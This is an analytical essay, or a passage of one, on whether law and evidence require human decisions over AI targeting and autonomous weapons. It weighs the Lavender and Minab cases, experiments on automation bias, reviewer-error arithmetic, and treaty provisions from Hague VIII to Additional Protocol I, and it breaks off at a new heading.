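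The 20-second figure came from one source describing their own practice, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports it as the time intelligence officers spent. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the commanders, who had the most control, had decided how many mistakes to tolerate, and a more attentive officer below them would still have been working within that decision.

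The evidence for the 10% error rate is even weaker. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* describes the corresponding figure of 90% accuracy as an unvalidated operator claim with no stated denominator. The 10% could be a share of everyone the system marked, of a sample that somebody checked, or of the targets the army struck. If it applied to all of the roughly 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, it would mean about 3,700 mistakes, but nobody has shown that it does. It is also unclear how anyone established who really was a militant.

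Even if neither number is reliable, a check that the target is male can catch a machine's mistake only if the target is a woman. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* says that many officers went no further than that check. If so, their review would have missed most errors, however carefully they did it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The missiles appear to have hit the building they were aimed at, which was on the target list as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

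Senior American officials have openly credited AI with a large part in the campaign, saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven is Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data input. How it contributed to the error at Minab is less certain, because most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran Bloomberg's account as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

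The officials described several missed chances. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows play markings on the ground. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Before the war, planners used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why it had not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

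However, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts can be true only if the alerts appeared in a different system from the one people relied on, or if the people who saw them were not the people who expected them. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The article adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

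A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon has declined to comment on the finding. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that officials intended to withhold their own report until after the elections at the earliest. The broad facts of the strike are well established, but claims about how much AI contributed to it rest on anonymous accounts.

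The Minab strike is poor evidence for leaving attacks to machines, and not very good evidence for human control either. American doctrine already puts intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews between a target's nomination and the strike. Another person reading the same database entry would probably not have helped, but a person with a recent photograph, or a program that compared photographs, might have. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target, including ones that human reviewers missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

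The Pentagon had built up teams to help with the third task, judging civilian harm. They map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. The Defense Secretary cut their staff by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab target, and it is unclear whether they would have noticed the school.

### Experiments on people who review AI advice

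In the military experiments, Horowitz and Kahn taught 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, a game in which they had to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

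Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew a little, and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners that fades with more knowledge. That is plausible, but their measure counts switches towards right and wrong answers alike, so it shows how much people relied on advice and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

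The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to the question. In May 2025 they gave the same game to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer, and at what happened when the algorithm's advice was wrong. After adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed the bad advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. (The paper also gives 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all trials, including those with good advice.)

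This is encouraging for anyone who wants officers to review machines. The cadets also switched their answers more often when they heard that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when they heard it was not (4.6%). But they were volunteers in a classroom survey, three years after the civilians took theirs, and the study cannot show that training caused the difference between the groups. The two groups scored about the same on rejecting good advice, but that measure cannot separate people who distrusted the algorithm from people who were confident in their first answer.

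Kahn and colleagues tested errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. The most important gap, which they acknowledge, is that they could not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The officials' account of Minab, in which staff waited for Maven to flag old intelligence, describes an error of omission.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that operators who were alert detected and classified threats no better with automatic cues than without them. With the cues, detection did not decline as operators tired. But tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, which is a problem if their job is to veto strikes.

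Civilian experiments often find much stronger deference. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by whether they had more dark or light cells. In the first phase, people who saw a simulated AI's advice misclassified 35% of the images it got wrong, or 32% if they had been told beforehand that it could err. People without the advice misclassified 4% of those images. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* likewise found that people became much worse at matching faces when the AI was wrong. It cites early evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing the machine's answer.

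Results like these may not apply well to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this kind of deference, known as automation bias, and four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also did, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. An officer approving a strike has much more reason to check a computer's output carefully than a paid online volunteer does, unless another 200 strikes are waiting for approval.

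The largest datasets cover many kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly before generative AI. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 1,955 results that AI agents collected from 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

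The second number suggests that a commander with an accurate machine may get worse results by adding a human reviewer. It is limited evidence, because the results vary enormously and come from many fields, including writing, medicine and programming. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better performer was chosen after the results were known. Within that average, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work than when they did not, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments. In targeting, software might match the shape of a vehicle while an analyst finds out who has been living in the house beside it.

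### A worked example

In this invented example, a system proposes 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on wrong targets. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound strikes. That prevents 30 wrong strikes and leaves 20, but it also blocks 95 sound ones. A hurried reviewer catches only 10% of the errors, leaving 45 wrong strikes. Suppose the hurried reviewer also rejects 10% of the sound strikes, and that a later machine proposes only 5 wrong targets in 1,000.

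| Arrangement | Wrong strikes carried out | Sound strikes lost | Wrong strikes as a share of all carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Careful reviewer | 20 | 95 | 2.3% |
| Hurried reviewer | 45 | 95 | 5% |
| Better machine, no review | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Better machine, careful reviewer | 2 | about 100 | 0.2% |

The careful reviewer prevents about three sound strikes for every wrong one. On the instrumental view, that is usually worth it, because a wrong strike may kill a family, while a commander can often check a lost target again and strike it later. It might not be worth it if the lost targets were rockets about to hit a town. The legal duty to take feasible precautions would probably also require her review when there is time for it.

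The hurried reviewer rejects wrong and sound strikes at the same rate, so he does no better than drawing lots. He prevents five wrong strikes only because he reduces the total number of strikes. On the instrumental view, he should be given more time, better information or fewer proposals to review, or be replaced with a check that works. Having a person approve every strike is not, on this view, enough reason to keep him as he is.

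How quickly one reviewer becomes the other depends on the number of items to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where mistakes are costly, gives a condition for review to be real: V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Reviewing 1,000 proposals takes about 167 hours at ten minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that 20 people in an American corps using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller staff also leaves fewer people who might notice a problem.

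*Flow-by-Flow* also gives the number of errors that reviewers miss as Vp(1 − d), where p is the share of items that are wrong and d is the share of those that reviewers catch. The careful reviewer, checking 1,000 proposed strikes, misses 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 20 errors. If the system proposes 2,000 strikes and haste cuts d to 0.1, the reviewer misses 90. The institution learns mainly from the errors it catches, which number Vpd. The careful reviewer reports 30 errors and the hurried one 10, so headquarters may conclude that the system has improved when in fact the checking has got worse.

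Review is harder to defend with the later machine, which picks only 5 wrong targets in 1,000. The careful reviewer prevents 3 wrong strikes but loses about 100 sound ones, or 33 for each wrong strike prevented. Someone who thought her indispensable when the ratio was three to one might reasonably hesitate. Her own performance may also decline as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people wrongly deferred to automation more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. On the instrumental view, then, a reviewer can be necessary one year and inadvisable a few years later, even though the principle hasn't changed.

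A second reviewer helps only if she makes different mistakes from the first. Two careful reviewers with independent sources would let through 8 wrong strikes, instead of 20 with one reviewer, but they would also block about 180 sound ones. If both relied on the same out-of-date photograph, they could still let through 20 wrong strikes.

### The case for a fixed rule

Someone who cares only about results can still want a fixed rule of human control if performance is too uncertain to judge case by case. The worked example assumed everyone knew the error rates, but in war people mostly don't know them.

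Militaries use weapons in places where nobody tested them. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the testing is incomplete. Engineers can seldom prove how such a system will behave, so they rely on simulations and trials. When nobody can explain an output, it is hard to find where a failure began. Data from one war may also be a poor guide to another. A system that errs 5% of the time on a desert test range might err 1% or 30% of the time in a flooded suburb full of people fleeing in farm vehicles, and the commander may not learn which until afterwards.

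Identical software also makes identical mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 human gunners each have an independent 5% chance of firing at the wrong thing. They will make about 50 mistakes, scattered over time and place. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of one weapon share a flaw that has a 5% chance of appearing in the next battle and would make every copy fire at the wrong thing. The average is again 50, but there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance of 1,000. If a commander has to approve attacks in batches of 20, and sees the results of each batch before approving the next, she may stop after 20 wrong strikes. This seems to be the best instrumental argument for human control, because the commander does not have to be more accurate than the machine, only to notice that something has gone badly wrong.

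An enemy will also look for such flaws. Once its soldiers discover that a certain pattern of paint or heat makes a weapon ignore a tank, or mistake a bus for one, earlier test results are out of date, and the trick works on every copy of the weapon until somebody changes the software. People fall for decoys too, but they don't all fall for the same one at the same time, and they can warn each other.

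Finally, a rule that depends on accuracy would let the companies and armed forces that know most about a weapon supply the deciding figure, and both have reasons to exaggerate it. Companies want contracts, and armed forces want to keep using what they have bought. Lavender's operators were the source of the claim that it was 90% accurate, and the Pentagon has been slow to release its own findings on Minab. The cadets' good sense offers little protection against exaggeration, because they trusted an adviser more when told it was well tested, and a false assurance might have worked just as well.

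Together these are good reasons for caution, but they support only some kinds of rule. A requirement that a person approve each strike would forbid useful defences against rockets, and even the hurried reviewer would satisfy it. Militaries could also easily claim falsely to have met it, as the dispute over 20 seconds shows. Limits on the number of attacks between reviews, on area and on duration would address repeated errors more directly, and investigators could check them against records. Human Rights Watch asks for something similar when it says that control must cover speed and scale and stay within users' "cognitive capacities". Its briefing concerns AI that advises people, and it wants a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, but the point applies to both kinds of system.

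### Whether testing and legal review are enough

The United States replies, as Ney did, that states should review each weapon instead of adopting a new rule. The Lieber Institute article explains that Directive 3000.09 adds verification and realistic trials in relevant environments to the legal review. Commanders then set the mission's limits, and operators monitor the weapon and intervene when necessary.

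A competent programme of this kind could address each of these worries. Reviewers could approve a weapon only for the conditions in which it had passed its trials, so an anti-ship missile would not be approved for use against trucks. Commanders could introduce new software in a few units first, and shut it down everywhere after an unexplained failure. Testers could play the enemy and try to fool the sensors. Independent laboratories could check the maker's figures. For a weapon with a narrow job in a stable setting, such as shooting down rockets, such a programme is probably better than a general rule, because it depends on facts about the weapon.

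The argument is less convincing for weapons that must pick out vehicles or people in a changing city. Trials cannot cover deceptions the enemy has not yet invented, and a state that tests its own weapons still has the same interest in a favourable result. The competent programme it assumes is also partly hypothetical, since recent American reviews have had short deadlines and missing staff. Human Rights Watch adds that withdrawing a weapon after it fails is not enough, because by then it has been tested on the people it hit. The Lieber Institute article is sympathetic to the American position but warns that the flexible standard may become more formal than substantive without minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and stricter control over the riskiest functions.

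Reviewing a weapon is also different from reviewing a target. The Tomahawk is a familiar missile, but further testing would not have revealed that a building in Minab had become a school; somebody had to check the building. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a faster method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for not checking, and that seems right whether a person or a machine does the checking.

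The test question removes most of these difficulties by assumption. If a weapon has been shown to obey every rule as well as people do, in the conditions where it will be used and against an enemy trying to fool it, the four reasons for a fixed rule are much weaker for that weapon. A government might still keep the fixed rule for the whole class, because granting one exception would give every manufacturer a reason to claim another. On instrumental grounds, the sensible compromise is to require human control by default and make anyone who wants an exception prove the case to someone who does not gain from granting it.

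## What treaties on weapons and command say about human control

Ney claims that existing treaties do not seek to enhance human control "as such." This can be checked against two groups of treaties. Some restrict particular weapons, mostly mines, which have killed without anyone's decision for well over a century. Others require that a responsible person command an armed force, a warship or a prison camp. Even if a commander violates a treaty merely by lacking control, the treaty may require control only to protect civilians. Checking the claim therefore requires looking at both the treaties' wording and the reasons states gave for it.

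### Sea mines and the one-hour limit

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two navies laid thousands of contact mines around Port Arthur, in northern China. These mines explode when any hull touches them, and many broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. Papers in the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906) report that an American squadron passed the Shantung Promontory safely in September 1905, and that an hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a drifting mine. The steamer sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people.

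The Secretary of State concluded that belligerents should use sea mines only under "conditions of reasonable control" over where the mines were dangerous and for how long. Directive 3000.09 limits autonomous weapons in the same two ways. The American government was therefore asking for control over a weapon more than a century before the Pentagon's lawyers took up the subject.

States adopted Hague Convention VIII the following year. Article 1 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them "ceases to control them" (*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, 1907, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss.

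Floating mines must have a mechanism that makes them harmless within an hour after human control over them ends. A navy that lays them without this mechanism breaks the rule even if the mines sink only enemy warships, or nothing at all. In that respect, the rule resembles a free-standing one. But it does not require anyone to control a mine when it explodes, and during that hour the mine may sink whatever touches it.

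The reason given in the preamble is to secure peaceful navigation as far as possible despite the war. In 1906, the US Navy wrote that between the belligerents themselves, mines "in any form" were no more objectionable than torpedoes or submarines. It was concerned about the danger to neutral ships and had no special objection to uncontrolled mines killing enemy sailors.

One delegate at The Hague came close to complaining about the manner of killing. In the Online Library of Liberty's *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, A. Pearce Higgins records that Triana, the delegate of Colombia, found it pitiable that brave men advancing on their foe should die by a device laid by "an absent enemy". He was objecting on behalf of combatants, whom the enemy may lawfully kill, so the objection cannot be about indiscriminate harm. Yet his amendment would have let states defend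 their coasts with anchored mines, which also kill when the enemy who laid them is absent. It won 16 votes to 15, short of the absolute majority it needed. The delegates unanimously accepted the article requiring precautions for peaceful shipping, and Higgins reports that every speaker supported protecting neutrals.

The United States ratified the convention in 1909, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). The treaty binds only if every belligerent is a party, and the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. Even so, the article concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines. The convention shows that states can write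 a one-line limit on uncontrolled weapons into a treaty without agreeing on a theory of control.

### Anti-personnel mines and the Ottawa Convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines outright. It defines them as mines designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to injure or kill. A mine that a soldier sets off by pressing a switch falls outside this definition.

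The Claymore, a small curved mine that throws steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier watches the path and fires it when he sees the enemy. If he attaches a tripwire and leaves, the same device becomes a banned anti-personnel mine, because the victim now sets it off.

The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines however accurately they can distinguish between people. Even a mine that could tell a soldier from a child without error would be banned, because a person's presence would set it off. The convention also has no exception for mines that destroy themselves after a few days. In 1997 the United States asked for exceptions, including one for self-destructing anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and it stayed out of the treaty when other states refused.

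This is the best evidence against Ney in any weapons treaty, but the convention leaves out mines designed to be set off by vehicles, which also explode without anyone deciding when. If the negotiators had wanted to protect human control for its own sake, they would have had no reason to exclude these mines. A difference in danger explains the exclusion much better, because people on foot, many of them civilians, set off anti-personnel mines for decades after a war. The preamble focuses on this danger. It refers to the hundreds of people, especially children, whom these mines kill or maim every week, and to the way the mines hold up reconstruction and the return of refugees. It cites the rule of distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering, but does not mention who should decide to kill.

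The ban could still cover some autonomous weapons. The convention defines a mine as a munition placed "under, on or near the ground or other surface area". A drone that landed beside a footpath and waited to explode when somebody walked past would arguably be a mine, but the same drone would not be one if it circled overhead with the same sensor.

Citing the threat from Russia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban convention in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine, which could not complete a withdrawal while at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. These governments argued that their armies needed mines, not that mines had become discriminating enough to need no human trigger. The departures therefore do little to settle the dispute over what the convention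 was for, but they make it harder to claim that customary law now binds every state to the ban. They also suggest that a party might abandon a fixed rule on autonomous weapons if it felt seriously threatened.

### Watching a minefield or setting a timer

The five states that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II to the CCW, as is the United States. The 1996 protocol restricts mines without banning them. It is a fair test of Ney's claim because his government had offered the CCW and its protocols as its examples.

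Under the protocol, an army that lays ordinary anti-personnel mines by hand must mark and fence the area and have soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out. It needs neither the fence nor the soldiers if the mines disable themselves. At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, and each mine must have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must have these mechanisms even if soldiers guard the area.

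Under the protocol, an army may therefore replace human supervision with a timer, and it must use a timer for scattered mines whether or not anyone is monitoring them. These rules would make little sense if the negotiators had valued human supervision in itself. They fit the instrumental view almost perfectly, because people monitor a minefield to keep civilians away from live mines, and monitoring no longer serves that purpose once the mines are inactive.

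However, the protocol doesn't show that machines judge well, because a timer makes no judgments. It ends the danger on a date the army chose in advance, and many supporters of human control would count that limit as a form of human control.

### The cluster munition exemption

A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans most cluster munitions. Its negotiators wanted to prohibit those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase from the Wellington declaration, which appears in *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2008).

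The definition in the text from the Parliament of Australia exempts a munition that meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each of these must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed "to detect and engage a single target object", and have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The SMArt 155 shell, one of the American examples of useful autonomy, releases two submunitions that each search an area chosen by the gunner for an armoured vehicle.

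This favours the American reading. The negotiators wanted to address a weapon's indiscriminate effects, and they accepted a machine that selects its own target as part of the solution. They did not require a person to choose the vehicle. They wrote their reason into the definition: "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions".

But the exemption tells us little about whether states would let a sensor replace a person, because here the sensor replaces chance. A gunner who fires a cluster shell without sensors does not choose individual vehicles either, since the bomblets explode wherever they land. A munition must also meet every condition to be exempt. One with a hundred submunitions would not qualify because it has too many, however good their sensors, and no submunition may stay dangerous for long. The general rules still apply, so an exempt weapon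 is not lawful in every attack.

Article 1 of the cluster munitions convention also excludes mines from its scope. A good sensor can therefore help exempt an anti-tank submunition from that convention, but no sensor can exempt an anti-personnel mine from the mine ban treaty. The submunition searches for armoured vehicles for a few seconds over an area someone has just chosen, while the mine may remain in place for thirty years before a person sets it off. Negotiators seem to have cared far more about the kind of target and how long the weapon stays active than about whether a machine made the final selection.

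### Responsible command

The law on command is older than most weapons treaties and applies much more widely. Article 1 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, the rules on land warfare annexed to the Fourth Hague Convention, treats a force as a lawful belligerent only if it is "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". Article 43 of Protocol I likewise defines armed forces as those under a command responsible to a party for the conduct of its subordinates, with a disciplinary system that enforces the law. Article 86 covers superiors who fail to prevent breaches, and article 87 requires commanders to prevent and suppress breaches by members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control".

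These articles explicitly require human control, but over people. They don't cover control of a missile, which is not a subordinate and can't be disciplined. This wording fits the United States' position that the law of armed conflict imposes duties on persons and not on weapons. The crew who launch an autonomous weapon are still subordinates, so their commander must control them, including by stopping them from using a weapon they don't understand.

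*Command Responsibility* (2021), an article in the Journal of National Security Law & Policy, proposes using command responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control over machines. It lists command responsibility with distinction, proportionality and precautions among the principles most relevant to autonomous weapons. Ney left it out of his own list when he described what treaties seek, though he praised responsible command later in the speech. The analogy has some appeal, but it would probably disappoint anyone who wants a person to approve every strike, because a colonel doesn't approve each shot her soldiers fire. She trains them, gives them orders and steps in when she learns of a problem.

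The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 contains a stricter rule, though it governs prisoner-of-war camps rather than the choice of targets. Article 39 requires every camp to be under the immediate authority of "a responsible commissioned officer" of the regular armed forces. A state that ran a camp entirely by software would breach this rule, however well it fed, housed and protected the prisoners, because no officer would be in charge. The United States and practically every other state are parties to the convention.

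Article 39 of the Third Geneva Convention comes very close in form to a free-standing rule of human control, but its purpose is still to protect the prisoners. The officer in charge of the camp must keep a copy of the convention, make sure that the staff and guards know it, and answer to his government for applying it. The drafters chose one means of protection and made it compulsory, so a state cannot substitute another arrangement by showing that it would work as well.

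### The Yamashita judgment

Ney himself quoted the US Supreme Court's statement in *In re Yamashita* that the law of war "presupposes" that armies will avoid violating it "through the control of the operations of war by commanders". He did not name the case, and he was discussing a different point, how regular armies differ from terrorist groups. But if the law presupposes control by commanders, it seems odd to call control merely useful.

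General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. American prosecutors listed 123 acts by troops under him, including a massacre that they said killed more than 25,000 unarmed civilians in Batangas province. They charged him with failing in his duty "to control the operations of the members of his command", not with ordering the crimes. In 1946 the US Supreme Court held that such a failure violated the law of war and that a military commission could try him for it.

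In its judgment, available on the legal website Justia, the Court explained why commanders have this duty. The law aims to protect civilians and prisoners from brutality, and that aim would largely fail if commanders could neglect reasonable protective measures without punishment. From this the Court concluded, in the sentence that Ney quoted, that armies avoid violations through control. Like Ney, the Court therefore treated control as a means, but as one that commanders may not neglect, which is stronger than calling it "useful".

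The Court was writing about soldiers, asking whether a commander must control "the troops under his command" and warning of what "an uncontrolled soldiery" does in hostile territory. Every treaty provision it relied on, beginning with article 1 of the Hague Regulations, addresses commanders and the people or places in their charge. The phrase "operations of war" is wide enough to include weapons, and a critic of autonomous weapons could fairly argue that the Court's reasoning extends to them, since civilians need protection from a commander's neglect of his drones as well as his infantry. But the Court required a commander to take measures "within his power and appropriate in the circumstances". Applied to weapons, that requirement adds little to the duty of feasible precautions in article 57.

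Textbooks differed even on the meaning of "responsible", as Justice Murphy showed in his dissent, extracted in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* (1946). In some, the word meant that the commander answers to a higher authority, while in one it meant only "a capacity of exercising effective control". Murphy mainly objected that American forces had deliberately wrecked Yamashita's communications and then condemned him for losing control. The majority replied that nobody had held him responsible for failing to take measures beyond his control.

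Their exchange does suggest one way an autonomous weapon could make a commander's position worse. Yamashita could say that the enemy had taken away his control, whereas a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall has chosen to give up hers. If she had good reason to expect it to attack only lawful targets, however, nothing in the judgment suggests that launching it would breach her duty.

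### Warships and aircraft that nobody commands

Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, point out that a warship must be under the command of a commissioned officer, and a military aircraft under that of a member of the armed forces. Only such craft may exercise belligerent rights, above all the right to take part in hostilities. If a vessel became so autonomous that nobody in the armed forces commanded it, it would stop being a warship and would have no right to attack, however well it distinguished lawful targets from unlawful ones.

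The warship definition goes back to another Hague convention of 1907, on turning merchant ships into warships. According to the historian Michael J. Crawford, the intent was to reaffirm the abolition of privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. The drafters wanted to know that an armed ship belonged to a state. They were not addressing weapons that choose their own targets, although the definition now looks like a legal limit on autonomy that has nothing to do with accuracy.

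It is also unclear how much command the definition requires. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark include preprogrammed or automated craft in their definitions of military aircraft, and a 2013 expert manual on air warfare includes aircraft "preprogrammed" by a crew under military discipline. Massingham and colleagues think that remote control poses no great difficulty and that a craft following a fixed program arguably remains under command. They are less sure about a system that keeps learning from its surroundings, and complain that states have widened their definitions without explaining the limit.

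Two years later, the same three lawyers, Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie, examined the question at length in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*. Applying the usual rules for interpreting treaties, they found that militaries had understood "under the command" in different ways, and that neither the context nor the purpose of the treaties settled its meaning. They therefore turned to the drafting history and to what states have done since. They concluded that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, as long as the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

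This supports the Pentagon's position, since Ney defended autonomous functions because they "better effectuate the intent of the commanders and operators". But it is harder to apply to systems with broad orders. If an officer tells an unmanned submarine to patrol a strait for three months and sink hostile vessels, her intent may not settle whether it should fire on a trawler that is relaying radio messages. Somebody would have to decide whether the submarine was carrying out her intent or acting on a decision of its own. This question may soon arise in practice, because the US Navy plans to replace some crewed platforms with unmanned ones, as Imura notes in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*.

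### How much of the claim survives

Ney's claim holds up well as a statement about purposes. He qualified it with "as such", and he wrote that treaties seek distinction, proportionality and precautions "among other things". The recorded reasons for these rules are to protect neutral shipping, civilians and prisoners, to keep troops disciplined, and to distinguish a navy from a privateer. Triana's point about the absent enemy comes closest to objecting to uncontrolled killing itself, and the conference did not adopt even his limited amendment.

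Treaties do not leave human control to the discretion of whoever is fighting. A party to the Ottawa Convention cannot lay an anti-personnel mine and argue that it has served the treaty's purpose, even if the mine can perfectly distinguish combatants from civilians. Lawyers use a treaty's purpose to interpret unclear wording, and the Convention's wording is clear. Similarly, a state cannot leave a prisoner-of-war camp without an officer in charge, even if the camp's software ensures that prisoners are treated humanely. In these cases control is a means to something else, but it is also an obligation that a state can breach without harming anyone.

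The weapon in the test question obeys every existing rule, so it has to obey these rules too. That excludes an attack by a warship that nobody commands and, for parties to the Ottawa Convention, an anti-personnel mine that its victim sets off. The rules also show that states have sometimes chosen a fixed requirement over a case-by-case judgement of performance, as supporters of a new rule now ask them to do. Ney could answer that those states were dealing with weapons that had already killed many civilians, and that they wrote narrow rules for particular dangers.

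The treaties on weapons and command are too narrow to cover the weapon that most of the argument is about, an armed drone that an officer has sent over a town to look for enemy vehicles. The drone isn't a mine, its operators have a commander, and it may be doing exactly what she intends. If existing law requires a person to decide on each of the drone's attacks, that requirement must come from another source.

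## Whether the rules on attacks require a human decision

The most likely source of a requirement for a human decision is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions. It places the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm and refrain from disproportionate attacks on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The law of armed conflict binds states, armed groups and people, not drones, so a person must carry out these duties. Lawyers disagree about whether the person must do so for each strike, and how far in advance.

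The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the most detailed case that the rules require a human decision. The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law works only through what people decide and do. It cites the phrase "those who plan or decide" as an express reference to human assessment. It allows machines to carry out technical tasks, but says a person must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on.

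### What a person must do herself

A person can have a duty without having to do all the work herself. A taxpayer must file a correct return, but she may leave every calculation to software, and she is still liable for its mistakes. A judge has a stricter duty. If she signed a program's verdicts without reading them, the losing parties could fairly complain that nobody had judged their cases, even if every verdict was correct.

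Under Article 57, verifying a target is closer to a duty that can be met by any effective means, since doing everything feasible may include using a sensor that detects more than any person can see. Refraining from an excessive attack is closer to a duty that a person must carry out, because somebody has to weigh deaths against military advantage and decide.

The American government agrees that the duties bind persons, but in its view a commander can discharge all of them by deciding to use the weapon with due care. The US delegation repeated Ney's point about control "as such" in a 2020 statement to the GGE, *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies*. It also asked when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that a target is military, which presupposes that she sometimes may, and what a proportionality assessment should include for a weapon that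 selects its own targets. The United States had proposed conclusions on these and other issues but still thought the questions needed more work, which is slightly at odds with Ney's confidence that existing law is comprehensive.

Charles Trumbull, in *Autonomous Weapons*, agrees with the ICRC that the obligations fall on humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. But he argues that the law does not prohibit these weapons as a class, and that its existing provisions on weapons development, targeting and accountability can regulate them. He sets aside whether a future weapon could make the required judgements itself. This is consistent, because if only people can owe the duties, a more capable machine would still not take them over. The remaining dispute is about when a person has to perform them.

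### When an attack begins

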